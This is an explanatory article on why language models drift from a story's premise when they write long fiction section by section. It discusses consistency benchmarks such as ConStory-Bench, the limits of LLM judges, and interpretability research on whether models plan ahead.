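# Why long stories drift when a language model writes them section by section

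## How a story is written section by section, and what drift means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked for a short story, it usually writes the whole story at once. For a longer story, people often ask for one piece, put that piece back into the prompt and ask for the next, until the story is finished. This procedure is called chained continuation, and each piece, whether a chapter or part of one, is called a section. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a similar procedure as the common design for long fiction, in which the system first makes an outline, or plan of events, and then writes chapter by chapter.

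Drift is the growing mismatch between a new section and the story's premise, established facts, open threads, pacing or style. For example, a character's eyes may change colour, or a mystery from the opening may never come up again. A story can drift even when each section reads well on its own. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a system for checking and repairing long stories as a model writes them, describes drift as a continuing problem even for the strong commercial models that people now use for long-form writing.

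### Tokens, sampling and the context window

Language models handle text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words, so a 1,000-word section is roughly 1,300 tokens.

The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four candidates: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples, which means it picks one token at random according to these probabilities. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after it. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

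A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favors the more likely tokens. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the chance of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that chance to 0.95. Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but the result is generic and often repetitive, so in practice people keep some randomness. The same premise therefore produces a different story each time. A detail that came up by chance in the first paragraph becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything later.

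A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once, including the text it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists up to a million tokens for the company's recent models, with up to 128,000 tokens of output from a single request. That is roughly 750,000 English words of context and 96,000 of output. Early work on the problem had far less room. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system for writing stories of more than 2,000 words, limited the prompt and its continuation to a combined 1,024 tokens, or under 800 words.

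### The loop

An invented story of ten sections, each about 1,000 words, illustrates the procedure. Wilma Dunn, a surveyor who is deaf in her left ear, wants to prove that someone moved the boundary of her family's orchard. The council will auction the disputed strip at noon on Friday. All of this is in the premise. Section 1, set on the Monday, adds a clue when Wilma's neighbour, Carl Rusk, comes to the door with wet cement on his boots. The obvious way to use the clue is to reveal that Rusk dug up the boundary stone and reset it a few metres over.

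The first request to the model contains the premise and an instruction to write section 1. The second contains the premise, section 1 and the words "write the next section". The third contains both sections, and so on. The tenth request contains nine sections, or about 12,000 tokens, which is just over 1% of a million-token context window.

In the plain loop, nothing else passes from one request to the next. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes only the context and the computation on it, not the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). The model receives section 6 as text, just as it would if a person had typed it.

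Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, write this plain procedure as a formula and use it as a baseline: the model samples the next segment given all earlier segments and a minimal instruction. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole story. With $P$ for the premise, $I$ for the instruction and $s_t$ for section $t$,

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_{10}\mid P,I)=\prod_{t=1}^{10}p(s_t\mid P,\,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,I)$$

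Each of the ten factors is itself a product of about 1,300 token probabilities. The terms to the right of the bar are the premise, the earlier sections and the instruction, and none of them is a plan. When the model writes section 1, section 10 doesn't exist yet, so the model can put cement on Rusk's boots before anything has determined the cement's purpose in the story. Many different second sections would fit the first, and sampling picks one of them.

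The product is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence, so it could also describe a careful novelist's output. The difference is in how each factor is produced. A novelist may work from an outline, while the plain loop has only the prompt. A system that works from an outline adds it to the conditions to the right of the bar.

Models may also do some planning internally. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites interpretability research at Anthropic that found models planning a line or two of verse ahead, not a chapter. Models that reason before they answer can also sketch a plan in that hidden reasoning, and Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation by default on its recent models. "No plan" is therefore less accurate for some products than for the bare loop they are built on.

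The product also runs in only one direction. The model writes Section 3 once and then receives it as given text seven more times. If it contains a mistake, no step of the loop goes back to fix it. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the way people write. People plan, draft, rewrite whole passages and then correct details, while chained continuation only drafts.

### What the prompt carries

The formula assumes that the prompt contains every earlier section in full. An alternative is a rolling window, in which the prompt holds only the most recent part of the story. Yang and colleagues used one as their baseline. GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, wrote 256 tokens at a time from a prompt cut to its last 768 tokens. The premise was at the start of the prompt, so the description, taken literally, means that it had been cut by the fourth of twelve passages.

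A rolling summary takes the place of the story's full text, and a model rewrites it after each section. In the version Wan and Chen tested, the next chapter's prompt contained the outline and the current summary but none of the earlier prose.

The three prompts for section 7 of Wilma's story would differ. The full text is about 6,000 words and includes the boots. A window of two sections starts at section 5, so it no longer includes them. A 300-word summary covers the whole plot so far, but it mentions the cement only if every rewrite of the summary has kept it.

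A person who types "write the next section" may not know whether the model receives all of the earlier text, only the most recent part, or a summary of the earlier parts. According to Anthropic, its programming interface keeps earlier turns in full, while chat interfaces can drop the oldest text first. Compaction, an optional feature, summarises the earlier parts of a conversation that is nearing the context limit.

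### Five kinds of drift

| Kind of drift | In Wilma's story |
|---|---|
| Leaving the premise | From section 5 on, Wilma is renovating a hotel in Lisbon. |
| Contradicting a fact | Wilma catches a whisper in her left ear. |
| Abandoning a thread | The story ends and the cement has never come up again. |
| Losing pace or repeating | Sections 4, 5 and 6 all close with Wilma staring at the same map and resolving to try harder. |
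| Shifting style | Dry third-person narration turns into Wilma's breathless first person in section 8. |

Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which works with Joseph Conrad's sea story, reserves "narrative drift" for passages that abandon the story's world. Its examples include scenes on land, icebergs in the China seas, and the literal-minded Captain MacWhirr as a philosopher with "clients". It classes repetition loops and broken grammar separately, as incoherence. The distinction is useful because a passage can be fluent and still abandon the story. But this definition of drift doesn't cover a scene aboard ship that has the right cast but gets the captain's age wrong, so contradictions need a separate definition.

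The benchmark in *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts consistency errors into five categories and nineteen subtypes, from mismatched names and dates to broken rules of magic. In one generated story, a box is labeled "Donations – 1983", but twelve paragraphs later a character recalls that her grandmother gave the contents away when the character was in middle school, which was in the late 1970s. Both passages are in chapter one, so a story doesn't have to be long to contain a contradiction. In another subtype, forgotten abilities, a character struggles with a problem that a skill established earlier would easily solve.

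But length does make the task harder. Wan and Chen argue that the number of characters, events and hints grows roughly in proportion to the text, and every new passage has to be compatible with all of them, so the burden grows faster than the story. Suppose each section about Wilma fixes twenty details. Section 2 then has 20 earlier details to respect and section 10 has 180, and adding these counts over all ten sections gives 900. For a story of twenty sections, the total would be 3,800.

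An abandoned thread is harder to point to than a contradiction, since the only evidence is a sentence that sets it up and the lack of any later follow-up. Wan and Chen treat planted clues, unanswered questions and promised confrontations as obligations that stay open until a later chapter meets them. Not all of them need an answer, and the scoring guide in *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for simulated role-play in literary worlds, separates threads that a story leaves open on purpose from those it sets up and never follows through on. A thread can't be called abandoned until the story ends, so in section 7 the cement is only unused.

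A story's pacing can fail even when the story contains no errors. In the comedy half of *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li and colleagues had models continue stand-up routines in segments of 30 to 60 words. Without extra guidance, an off-the-shelf model tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians alternate set-ups and punchlines. Each joke might work on its own, but the routine still lacks build-up. In *POLARIS*, a method for training small models to write stories, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) include pacing in their scoring guide and deduct points separately for structural drift and for too much summary. The nineteen subtypes in *Lost in Stories* include neither lost pace nor a departure from the premise, so a story can have almost no contradictions by that count and still have drifted badly.

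Style covers point of view, tone and the level of the language. One slip can also belong to several kinds at once. Yang and colleagues print a story about Shannon, a student who lands in the nineteenth century and is supposed to fall in love with a man named Jaxon. Early on, a single sentence gets both the voice and the facts wrong by switching to a first-person narrator, Shannon's friend Hannah, who has been dating Jaxon for over a year.

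### A good section in a failing story

Here is an invented passage from section 7, set on the Thursday night:

> Rain had got into the van. Her uncle sat on her left with the flask between his knees, and for a mile he said nothing. Then he said, so quietly that the wipers nearly drowned him out, "Your father sold that strip himself." Wilma kept her eyes on the road. She had heard every word. She would go to the records office when it opened again on Monday, and she would not go angry.

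An editor who read only this page would find little to correct, since it has a secret, a reason the secret wasn't told sooner, and a decision at the end. But the page conflicts with the premise in two places. Wilma cannot hear a murmur on her left side over the noise of the wipers. The auction will also be three days past by Monday, so her calm decision removes the deadline that was driving the plot.

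Nothing in the premise calls for the uncle's revelation, and it undercuts Wilma's whole case, but it may be the best thing in the story. A departure from the plan can be deliberate and good. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark of storytelling in open-ended simulated worlds, warns that a story can stay coherent just by changing very little. Its comparison also didn't support the expectation that moving away from a familiar plot must disrupt what the story has already established.

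Drift means unintended loss, and a reader cannot always tell from a single page whether a loss was intended. *Lost in Stories* acknowledges this limit in its own method, which treats every passage as either consistent or contradictory and cannot tell a surprise ending or delayed information from a mistake. If section 9 revealed that Wilma had been faking her deafness for years, the whisper in the van would become the turning point of the book. The Monday auction is harder to explain as intentional. Unless someone postpones it, the story has lost its deadline by accident.

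## How drift is measured and how much of it there is

Contradictions are the easiest part of drift to count, because each one involves two passages that cannot both be true. In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues present ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that counts contradictions in stories that 33 models and writing systems produced from the same 2,000 prompts.

### The prompts and the checker

OpenAI's o4-mini created each prompt by rewriting a story or writing request from one of seven public datasets as a request for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The 751 generation prompts give a bare situation, such as a dog with chronic pancreatitis whose owner has to put it on a strict diet. The 432 continuation prompts ask the model to extend the opening of a story, the 422 expansion prompts give a fairly complete plot to fill out, and the 395 completion prompts fix the beginning and the ending. The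 model writes the whole story in response to a single request, even for a continuation prompt.

The error categories divide into nineteen subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes | In Wilma's story |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates and seasons, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements | The auction is on Friday, then on the following Tuesday. |
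| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities | Wilma introduces herself to Rusk in section 6. |
| World-building | Core rules, social norms, geography | The orchard moves to the other side of the river. |
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities | Carl Rusk becomes Carl Rask. |
| Narrative style | Perspective, tone, style | "I" replaces "Wilma" halfway down a page. |

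An LLM judge, a language model that scores a text or finds its errors, counts the contradictions. The judge here is again o4-mini. It goes through the story once for each category and extracts passages that look likely to conflict. It then compares those passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and a short explanation. The last step puts these records into a structured file that a person can check.

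The judge compares passages of the story with each other, not with the prompt. If only the premise mentions Wilma's deafness, the judge can't quote a passage that the whisper in her left ear contradicts.

### From a count to a density

A long story has more room for errors than a short one, so Li and colleagues divide the number of contradictions by the length. The result is the consistency error density, or CED. For a story with $e$ contradictions and $w$ words,

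$$\mathrm{CED}=\frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

CED is the number of contradictions per 10,000 words, so an 8,000-word story with two contradictions has a CED of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. A model's score is the mean CED of its stories. Suppose a model has written five stories, one of 8,000 words with two contradictions, one of 10,000 with three, one of 6,000 with one, one of 8,000 with none and one of 800 with none. Their CEDs are 2.5, 3.0, 1.67, 0 and 0, so the model scores 1.43. Li and colleagues use the same five stories as an example in an appendix, but they divide all six contradictions by all 32,800 words and get 1.83. The results differ because the mean gives the 800-word story as much weight as a full-length one.

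The fragment also gets a perfect score, because it ends before any errors occur. To correct for that, a second measure ranks the stories that different models wrote from the same prompt by $w/(1+e)$, where $w$ is the number of words and $e$ the number of errors. An error-free story of 8,000 words gets 8,000 points, the same story with one error gets 4,000, and the fragment gets 800. This measure strongly favors length. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write at length, ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro even though its CED is about twice as high.

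### What ConStory-Bench found

| Model | CED | Average words | Contradictions found per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The judge found about one contradiction in every eleven stories for GPT-5 and about one in every three for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o had as few contradictions per story as GPT-5, but its stories were a seventh as long. The four systems with a CED above 3 all averaged fewer than 1,700 words per story, far below what the prompts asked for. A single contradiction in a 1,500-word story gives a CED of 6.7, so the highest scores partly reflect short stories. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leaderboard on Li and colleagues'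 project page was last updated in March 2026.

Most of the drift was in factual details and timelines. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these contributed 0.224 and 0.128 to the score, compared with 0.017 for characterisation. Most models did worst on generation prompts, where they had to invent nearly everything.

Within a model, the number of contradictions rose roughly in a straight line with story length, so their density stayed roughly constant. The fit was close for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (a correlation of 0.973) and loose for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478). Wan and Chen argue that the burden of staying compatible with earlier text grows faster than the story, so one might expect the density to rise. Models may be able to handle the extra burden over this range, or the judge may miss more contradictions in longer stories.

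Li and colleagues describe the contradictions as clustering between 40% and 60% of the way through. Their averages for particular subtypes are mostly a little earlier, from 34% for confused names to 49% for conflicting dates. The facts that these passages contradict come at about 20% to 24%. The average distance between a fact and its contradiction depends on the kind of error:

| Subtype | Average distance, as a share of the story |
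|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% |
| Dates and seasons | 29.7% |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% |
| Quantities | 23.8% |
| Core rules of the world | 23.4% |
| Names | 23.3% |
| Perspective | 4.7% |

In Wilma's story, a mistake about where the orchard lies would typically contradict text from three sections earlier. A slip in perspective would contradict text less than half a section away, so rereading the latest section would often be enough to catch it.

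The contradictions here come earlier, on average, than they would by chance. If the two conflicting passages were placed at random, the later one would fall, on average, two thirds of the way through the story. If stories simply got worse as they went on, the contradictions should cluster toward the end. Models may state most of their facts early and contradict them soon afterwards, but a judge that searches the later pages less thoroughly would produce the same pattern.

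The study also looked at how certain the model was when it wrote the erroneous passages. Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread over the candidates for the next token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when one token is certain and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. The four candidates after "So long and thanks for" give 1.75 bits. Li and colleagues measured two Qwen models, which averaged 1.14 and 1.07 bits over whole stories. Both averaged 1.28 bits in passages with contradictions, 12% and 19% above their whole-story averages.

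They suggest using a rise in entropy to trigger a check. But they compared the erroneous passages with the whole text rather than with correct passages of the same kind. A sentence that supplies a date or a surname probably leaves the model more options than one about somebody closing a door, and it is also the kind of sentence that can contradict something. Some of the difference may therefore come from stating specifics, whether or not they are correct.

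These results don't isolate the effect of chained continuation. Of the 33 systems, 31 wrote each story in a single response. The other two, SuperWriter and DOME, work in several steps and scored 0.674 and 1.033, well inside the range of the others, but no comparison holds the underlying model fixed. The figures therefore describe long stories by language models in general. They do show that a model can contradict itself even when it writes the whole story in a single response, with its earlier text in context.

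### How many errors the checker misses

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. The checker found 550 of them, or 55.0%. It did best on factual details (62.5%) and worst on narrative style (35.0%). Of the 622 errors it reported, 88.4% were among the planted ones. If it does equally well on natural errors, 100 reports imply about 160 real contradictions, and the estimate for GPT-5 rises from one in eleven stories to one in seven. Natural errors may well be subtler than planted ones, which would make the true number higher.

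Two professional web-novel writers searched the same stories and found far fewer, 17.1% according to the paper's text or an average of 13.9% according to its table. They earned a dollar a story and got through all 200 in two days, a pace at which few editors would catch a changed date, so the result is weaker evidence that people are bad at this task than it seems. The checker's advantage is that it goes through every story thoroughly, though it cannot tell a deliberate reversal from a mistake.

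Judges do much better when they have less text to search. NC-Bench's *Tests*, a results page from the writing-software company Novelcrafter, includes a task in which a model compares a passage with a story bible, a list of established facts about the story. The best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 99.7% with 40 entries and a passage of about 1,000 words. A judge given a whole story has no such list and must work out which of thousands of sentences state facts that matter.

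### Stories far longer than 10,000 words

This search becomes unreliable at the length of a novel. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge complete stories that an early version of their writing system had produced from 20 prompts. The judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The CED therefore fell from 1.78 at 20,000 words to 0.91 at 100,000. If it had stayed constant, the 100,000-word stories would have had about 18 contradictions each. Wan and Chen attribute the fall to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in so long a text, rather than to greater consistency in the longest stories.

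To address this, they keep the searched part of each story at about 10,000 words, whatever the story's length. They insert a marker before the last 7 of 15 chapters in most of the 20,000-word stories, the last 5 of 25 at 50,000 words and the last 4 of 40 at 100,000. The judge still receives the whole story but may report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker. They then use the number of words after the marker as the length when calculating the CED.

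Suppose Wilma's story grew to forty chapters. A whisper in her left ear in chapter 38 would count, even if only chapter 1 mentioned her deafness. Conflicting dates in chapters 5 and 12 would not count, because both chapters come before the marker.

The apparent improvement disappears with this method. Wan and Chen tested two systems at every length, each with two models, and all four combinations had a higher density at 100,000 words than at 10,000.

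The method only works if the judge can connect a late passage with a fact from 90,000 words earlier. Wan and Chen checked this by inserting 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories, with up to about 101,000 words between the two halves. The judge reported 119 of them in the right category, and distance made no difference. A weaker judge in an earlier trial had dropped from 93% on the shorter stories to 53% on the longer ones, so the result depends on which model is the judge. It also depends on the inserted statements, which were explicit and conspicuous. When Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs that agreed with each other, the judge still reported a quarter of them as the kind of contradiction being tested.

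A final window can also miss many contradictions, because it samples only the ending and Li and colleagues found most of them around or before the middle. The judge looks for abandoned threads across the whole story, but the formula divides their number by the words in the window alone, so they count for more in longer stories. In stories that Wan and Chen's system wrote with GPT-5.6 Luna, abandoned threads rose from 15% of all reports at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000, partly because of how they are counted.

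### Why scores from different papers don't compare

At 10,000 words, Wan and Chen's scores run from 6.4 to 16.8, whereas those in *Lost in Stories* run from 0.113 to 3.664. DOME, which appears in both papers, scores 1.033 in *Lost in Stories*, but Wan and Chen give it 11.4 with one model and 16.8 with another. The gap comes from a change in measurement rather than a tenfold decline in models' consistency in the months between the papers.

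One change was in the counting rule. According to Wan and Chen, the code that Li and colleagues released counts the subtypes with at least one contradiction, so three wrong dates in a story count once. Wan and Chen report that figure too, but the scores above come from their second count, which includes every reported contradiction. The second count makes the CED of the same stories 1.4 to 1.7 times higher. It also counts some errors more than once, because the judge reported a single planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average.

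Most of the gap remains, because DOME still scores 6.9 and 9.6 under the narrower rule. The judges were different models with different instructions, and instructions can matter a great deal. In a trial on twenty stories, Wan and Chen gave the same judge their new instructions, with and without markers in the text that flagged every chapter for inspection. The markers nearly tripled the number of reported errors, and a manual check found the reports about as accurate as those from the unmarked run. Of the confirmed errors found in either run, the unmarked run caught 38% and the marked run caught 91%.

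The effect also appears at 20,000 words. Stories from the early version of Wan and Chen's system scored 1.78 when the judge searched the whole text, while stories from the finished version, presumably no worse, scored 8.35 with the final window. Neither paper reports scores from both judges on the same stories, so it is unknown how much of the difference between the papers comes from the choice of judge. A low CED can mean that a story is consistent or that the judge reported few of its errors. Systems can be compared safely only within one paper, and even there the absolute number of errors is uncertain.

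### What a count of contradictions leaves out

CED misses changes of theme as well as lost pace and departures from the premise. For example, it would not detect that Wilma's story had dropped her family's claim to the land and become a competent thriller. It catches only some failures of payoff. The judge can report an abandoned plot element if the cement never comes up again, but if Rusk mentions in passing in section 10 that he has been mending a wall, the thread has technically returned, and the count doesn't reflect that the answer is disappointing.

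In the ConStory-Bench stories, factual errors tended to occur alongside errors of characterisation (a correlation of 0.304) and world-building (0.255). The taxonomy also includes errors of style, but these had almost no correlation with any other category. A story's scores in the other categories are therefore a poor guide to how much its style drifts, and fixing its factual errors would probably not reduce that drift.

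Researchers usually cover these gaps by asking a judge for a quality score. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro draw up five criteria for each prompt and score the story from 1 to 10 on each one. The averages for both systems stayed between 8.9 and 9.3 as length rose from 10,000 to 100,000 words. Quality may have held steady over that range, but the scores would look much the same if the judge were poor at telling a well-paced novel from a monotonous one.

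Language models may be unreliable judges of long creative texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' preferences between pairs of creative texts with those of experts. The texts averaged about 3,500 tokens (roughly 2,600 English words). Chance agreement would be about 50%. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts on 51% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 53%, and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, on 64%. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57%, but most of the other judges did about the same or slightly worse.

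Language models are better at judging stories from a Reddit writing forum. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) found that the best general-purpose model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences 73% of the time. The model still disagreed with people on more than one pair in four, and the task only required it to choose the better of two stories, not to find where one of them began to weaken.

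Human readers can mark that place, and *AutoFiction* (2026), a research platform with 41 AI-written books, collects their comments on chapters, notes on single paragraphs and reading times. In the first round of feedback, readers found interesting ideas and descriptions but complained of weak coherence over long stretches, repeated concepts, distracting details and poor dialogue. CED partly measures the coherence problem but none of the others.

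## Why each new section follows the last one and not an overall plan

A language model asked for the next section of a story could write many acceptable ones. Most would follow sensibly from the latest passage, but only some would bring the story closer to an ending that fits its premise.

### Three reasonable choices

At the end of section 1, Carl Rusk is standing at Wilma's door with wet cement on his boots. The story has until noon on Friday to get from there to proof that somebody moved the boundary. The next three sections might go like this:

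- **Section 2.** Wilma asks about the cement. Rusk says he has been mending the step of his henhouse, and she puts the kettle on.
- **Section 3.** Over tea, Rusk mentions that her late father used to help him with jobs like that. The remark sends Wilma to a box of her father's papers, where she finds an unopened letter from his brother.
- **Section 4.** It would be odd to find such a letter and do nothing, so she drives to the coast to look for her uncle.

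It is now Wednesday, Wilma is a hundred miles from the orchard, and the story is about two brothers who stopped speaking. Each section follows naturally from the last, and a judge counting contradictions would find none. But nobody is investigating the boundary, and the cement has an innocent explanation. Section 5 will probably be about the uncle, because the latest pages are about him.

Small losses like these add up. Suppose each new section has an 80% chance of keeping Wilma's case moving. The chance that all nine sections after the first do so is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. This calculation overstates the problem, because the premise may still be in the prompt and a later section can return to the case. But that section has to explain why Wilma dropped the case with the auction two days away.

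The chain rule implies that writing one token at a time doesn't make drift inevitable. Most novelists know the ending when they write the beginning, or revise the beginning to suit it, so a perfect predictor of novels would fit details such as the cement on Rusk's boots to the ending about as well as novelists do. The question is how far real models fall short of that predictor.

### Clues come before their payoffs

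Suppose Wilma is to win in section 9 with an old photograph that shows the boundary stone beside a pear tree. The solution will seem fair only if the reader has already seen the photograph, perhaps on her hallway wall in section 2. A novelist who thinks of the photograph only in section 9 can go back and add it to the hallway. Chained continuation never revises section 2, so the photograph has to first appear in the section that needs it. The cement has the opposite problem, since it is already in the story but later sections may never use it.

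*Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use an earlier clue at the point where it should matter. In one of its examples, from *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, a boot disappears from Sir Henry's hotel room, and the reader learns much later that the thief needed it to give the hound Sir Henry's scent. The researchers cut off book summaries just before a known payoff and asked six models for the next sentence. A judge gave that sentence 1 point if it matched the real payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff.

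With an ordinary prompt, the models averaged between 0.48 and 0.66, close to the score for a neutral sentence. Many of the continuations were plausible but ignored the clue. A system that kept track of clues and told the model which payoff was due scored between 0.78 and 0.94, unsurprisingly, since its prompt nearly gave away the answer. Some of the low scores may also be unfair, because a good sentence can delay a payoff or resolve a clue differently from the book. The models were fairly small, too. Still, they often failed to use the clue even though it was always in the prompt.

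### How far ahead models plan internally

A model might have a plan that never appears in its text. To look for one, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. They can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something about the future text from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers can change the activations and see whether the text changes.

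The best-known example of planning is Anthropic's 2025 finding that a model plans within a line or two of verse, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes and builds on. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found a representation of the rhyming word in the model's activations before the model had written it. When they altered such representations, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed, so the model was writing toward a planned word.

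Hanna and Ameisen separate two abilities in that example. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the earlier words to prepare for the future one, as the photograph in the hallway prepares for section 9. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest could plan for "accountant" well enough to write "an" rather than "a" before it. When the researchers replaced the planned rhyme sound in a couplet with another, the larger models ended on the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words in between prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Even the largest of these models rarely planned several tokens ahead.

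Results for other open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning of rhymes in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui found that probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and did better in larger models. Altering the activations, however, showed that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 relied on that information.

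*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph of a prose text from the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at the preceding paragraph break. One method copied the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. The other used a trained mapping from activations to text. For comparison, the researchers let the model continue from other starting points, such as the paragraph's first five tokens.

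| What the reconstruction started from | Similarity to the real next paragraph |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations put through the trained mapping | 0.55 |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break thus revealed about as much as the paragraph's first few words would. Pochinkov and colleagues estimated the lookahead at five to ten tokens. They also tried to recover an outline of the whole text from the activations at the end of the prompt. The recovered outline was at least moderately close in subject 54% of the time, but it shared even minimal details only 24% of the time. The match in subject is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompts already named the topics to cover.

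In a further test with Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions resembled the next paragraph's topic very little just before the break (0.12) and much more at the break (0.48). This suggests that the model works out each paragraph as it reaches it. But the models tested were small and wrote mostly about educational topics. The method also reads one token at a time, so it could miss a plan spread across many tokens.

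In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing story drift. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model marked the main events, about twelve per story, and labeled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes using the activations at the end of an event predicted the labels of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each label was.

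A person reading the story so far could also guess what sort of event was coming, so this result doesn't show that the model has a plan. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on the text alone, and the activations gave a clear advantage over these only for the very next event. No story was longer than 4,000 tokens, so events averaged a few hundred tokens at most, well under half of one section of Wilma's story. The labels are also very broad. Predicting that the next event will change a relationship is much less specific than predicting that Rusk will confess.

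A more optimistic result about planning has held up less well. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes that could often predict which animal would appear in a model's story before the model had written anything. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with one-sentence continuations, then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from another. If those activations had held a decision about the animal, the swap should have changed the animal to match. It did so less than 10% of the time. The decision could have been spread over earlier parts of the prompt, which the swap didn't change. But the wording of the generated sentences didn't point to a particular animal either, since a "small, curious" creature could be almost anything.

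None of these experiments tests whether a model writing section 1 has even a rough plan for section 10. They also provide little evidence about today's largest models, whose activations outside researchers generally cannot inspect. Planning does seem to improve with size, so those models may well plan further ahead, but none of these results shows planning even from one section to the next.

### Does next-token training discourage looking ahead?

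In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) worry that training might prevent a model from learning to plan at all. This worried them more than the common objection they start with, that small errors pile up as a model carries out a plan. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. That objection fits a sum with one right answer better than a story, which has many good versions.

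During ordinary training, a model predicts each token of a real text from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle to show how this can go wrong. Several paths lead outward from a central point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a list of all the links and the name of the goal, and it has to write the path from the center to the goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later point has just one way onward.

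During training, the model can see the correct first step when it predicts the later ones, so it can learn to predict those by looking up the next link, without using the goal. Only the first step is left to teach it to plan, and one token is too weak a signal. After training on 200,000 examples, the models reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new puzzles they did no better than picking a path at random, which is about 20% correct with five paths. When the researchers had the models write the path backward from the goal, even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle.

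Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories could work the same way. A novel might present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. Its author had to decide on the backstory early, but a model in training can predict the resolution from the pages before it. In Wilma's case, the model could learn that cement on a neighbour's boots often leads to his exposure, without learning that an author put the cement there for that purpose. Such a model would introduce conflicts at random and force endings onto them. They call this a conjecture and say it would be hard to test.

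*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) followed up this work by moving from puzzles with one answer to simple artificial tasks with many, which require either finding new connections or constructing new patterns. Next-token training produced short-sighted models that memorized too much, while methods that train on several tokens at once gave more varied and original results. These tasks are much simpler than fiction. The work on rhymes shows that language models can learn some lookahead despite next-token training, so this training probably makes lookahead harder to learn rather than impossible.

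Later training may also help. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could push a model to plan more, because the model then has to continue from its own choices and their consequences, but they did not test this.

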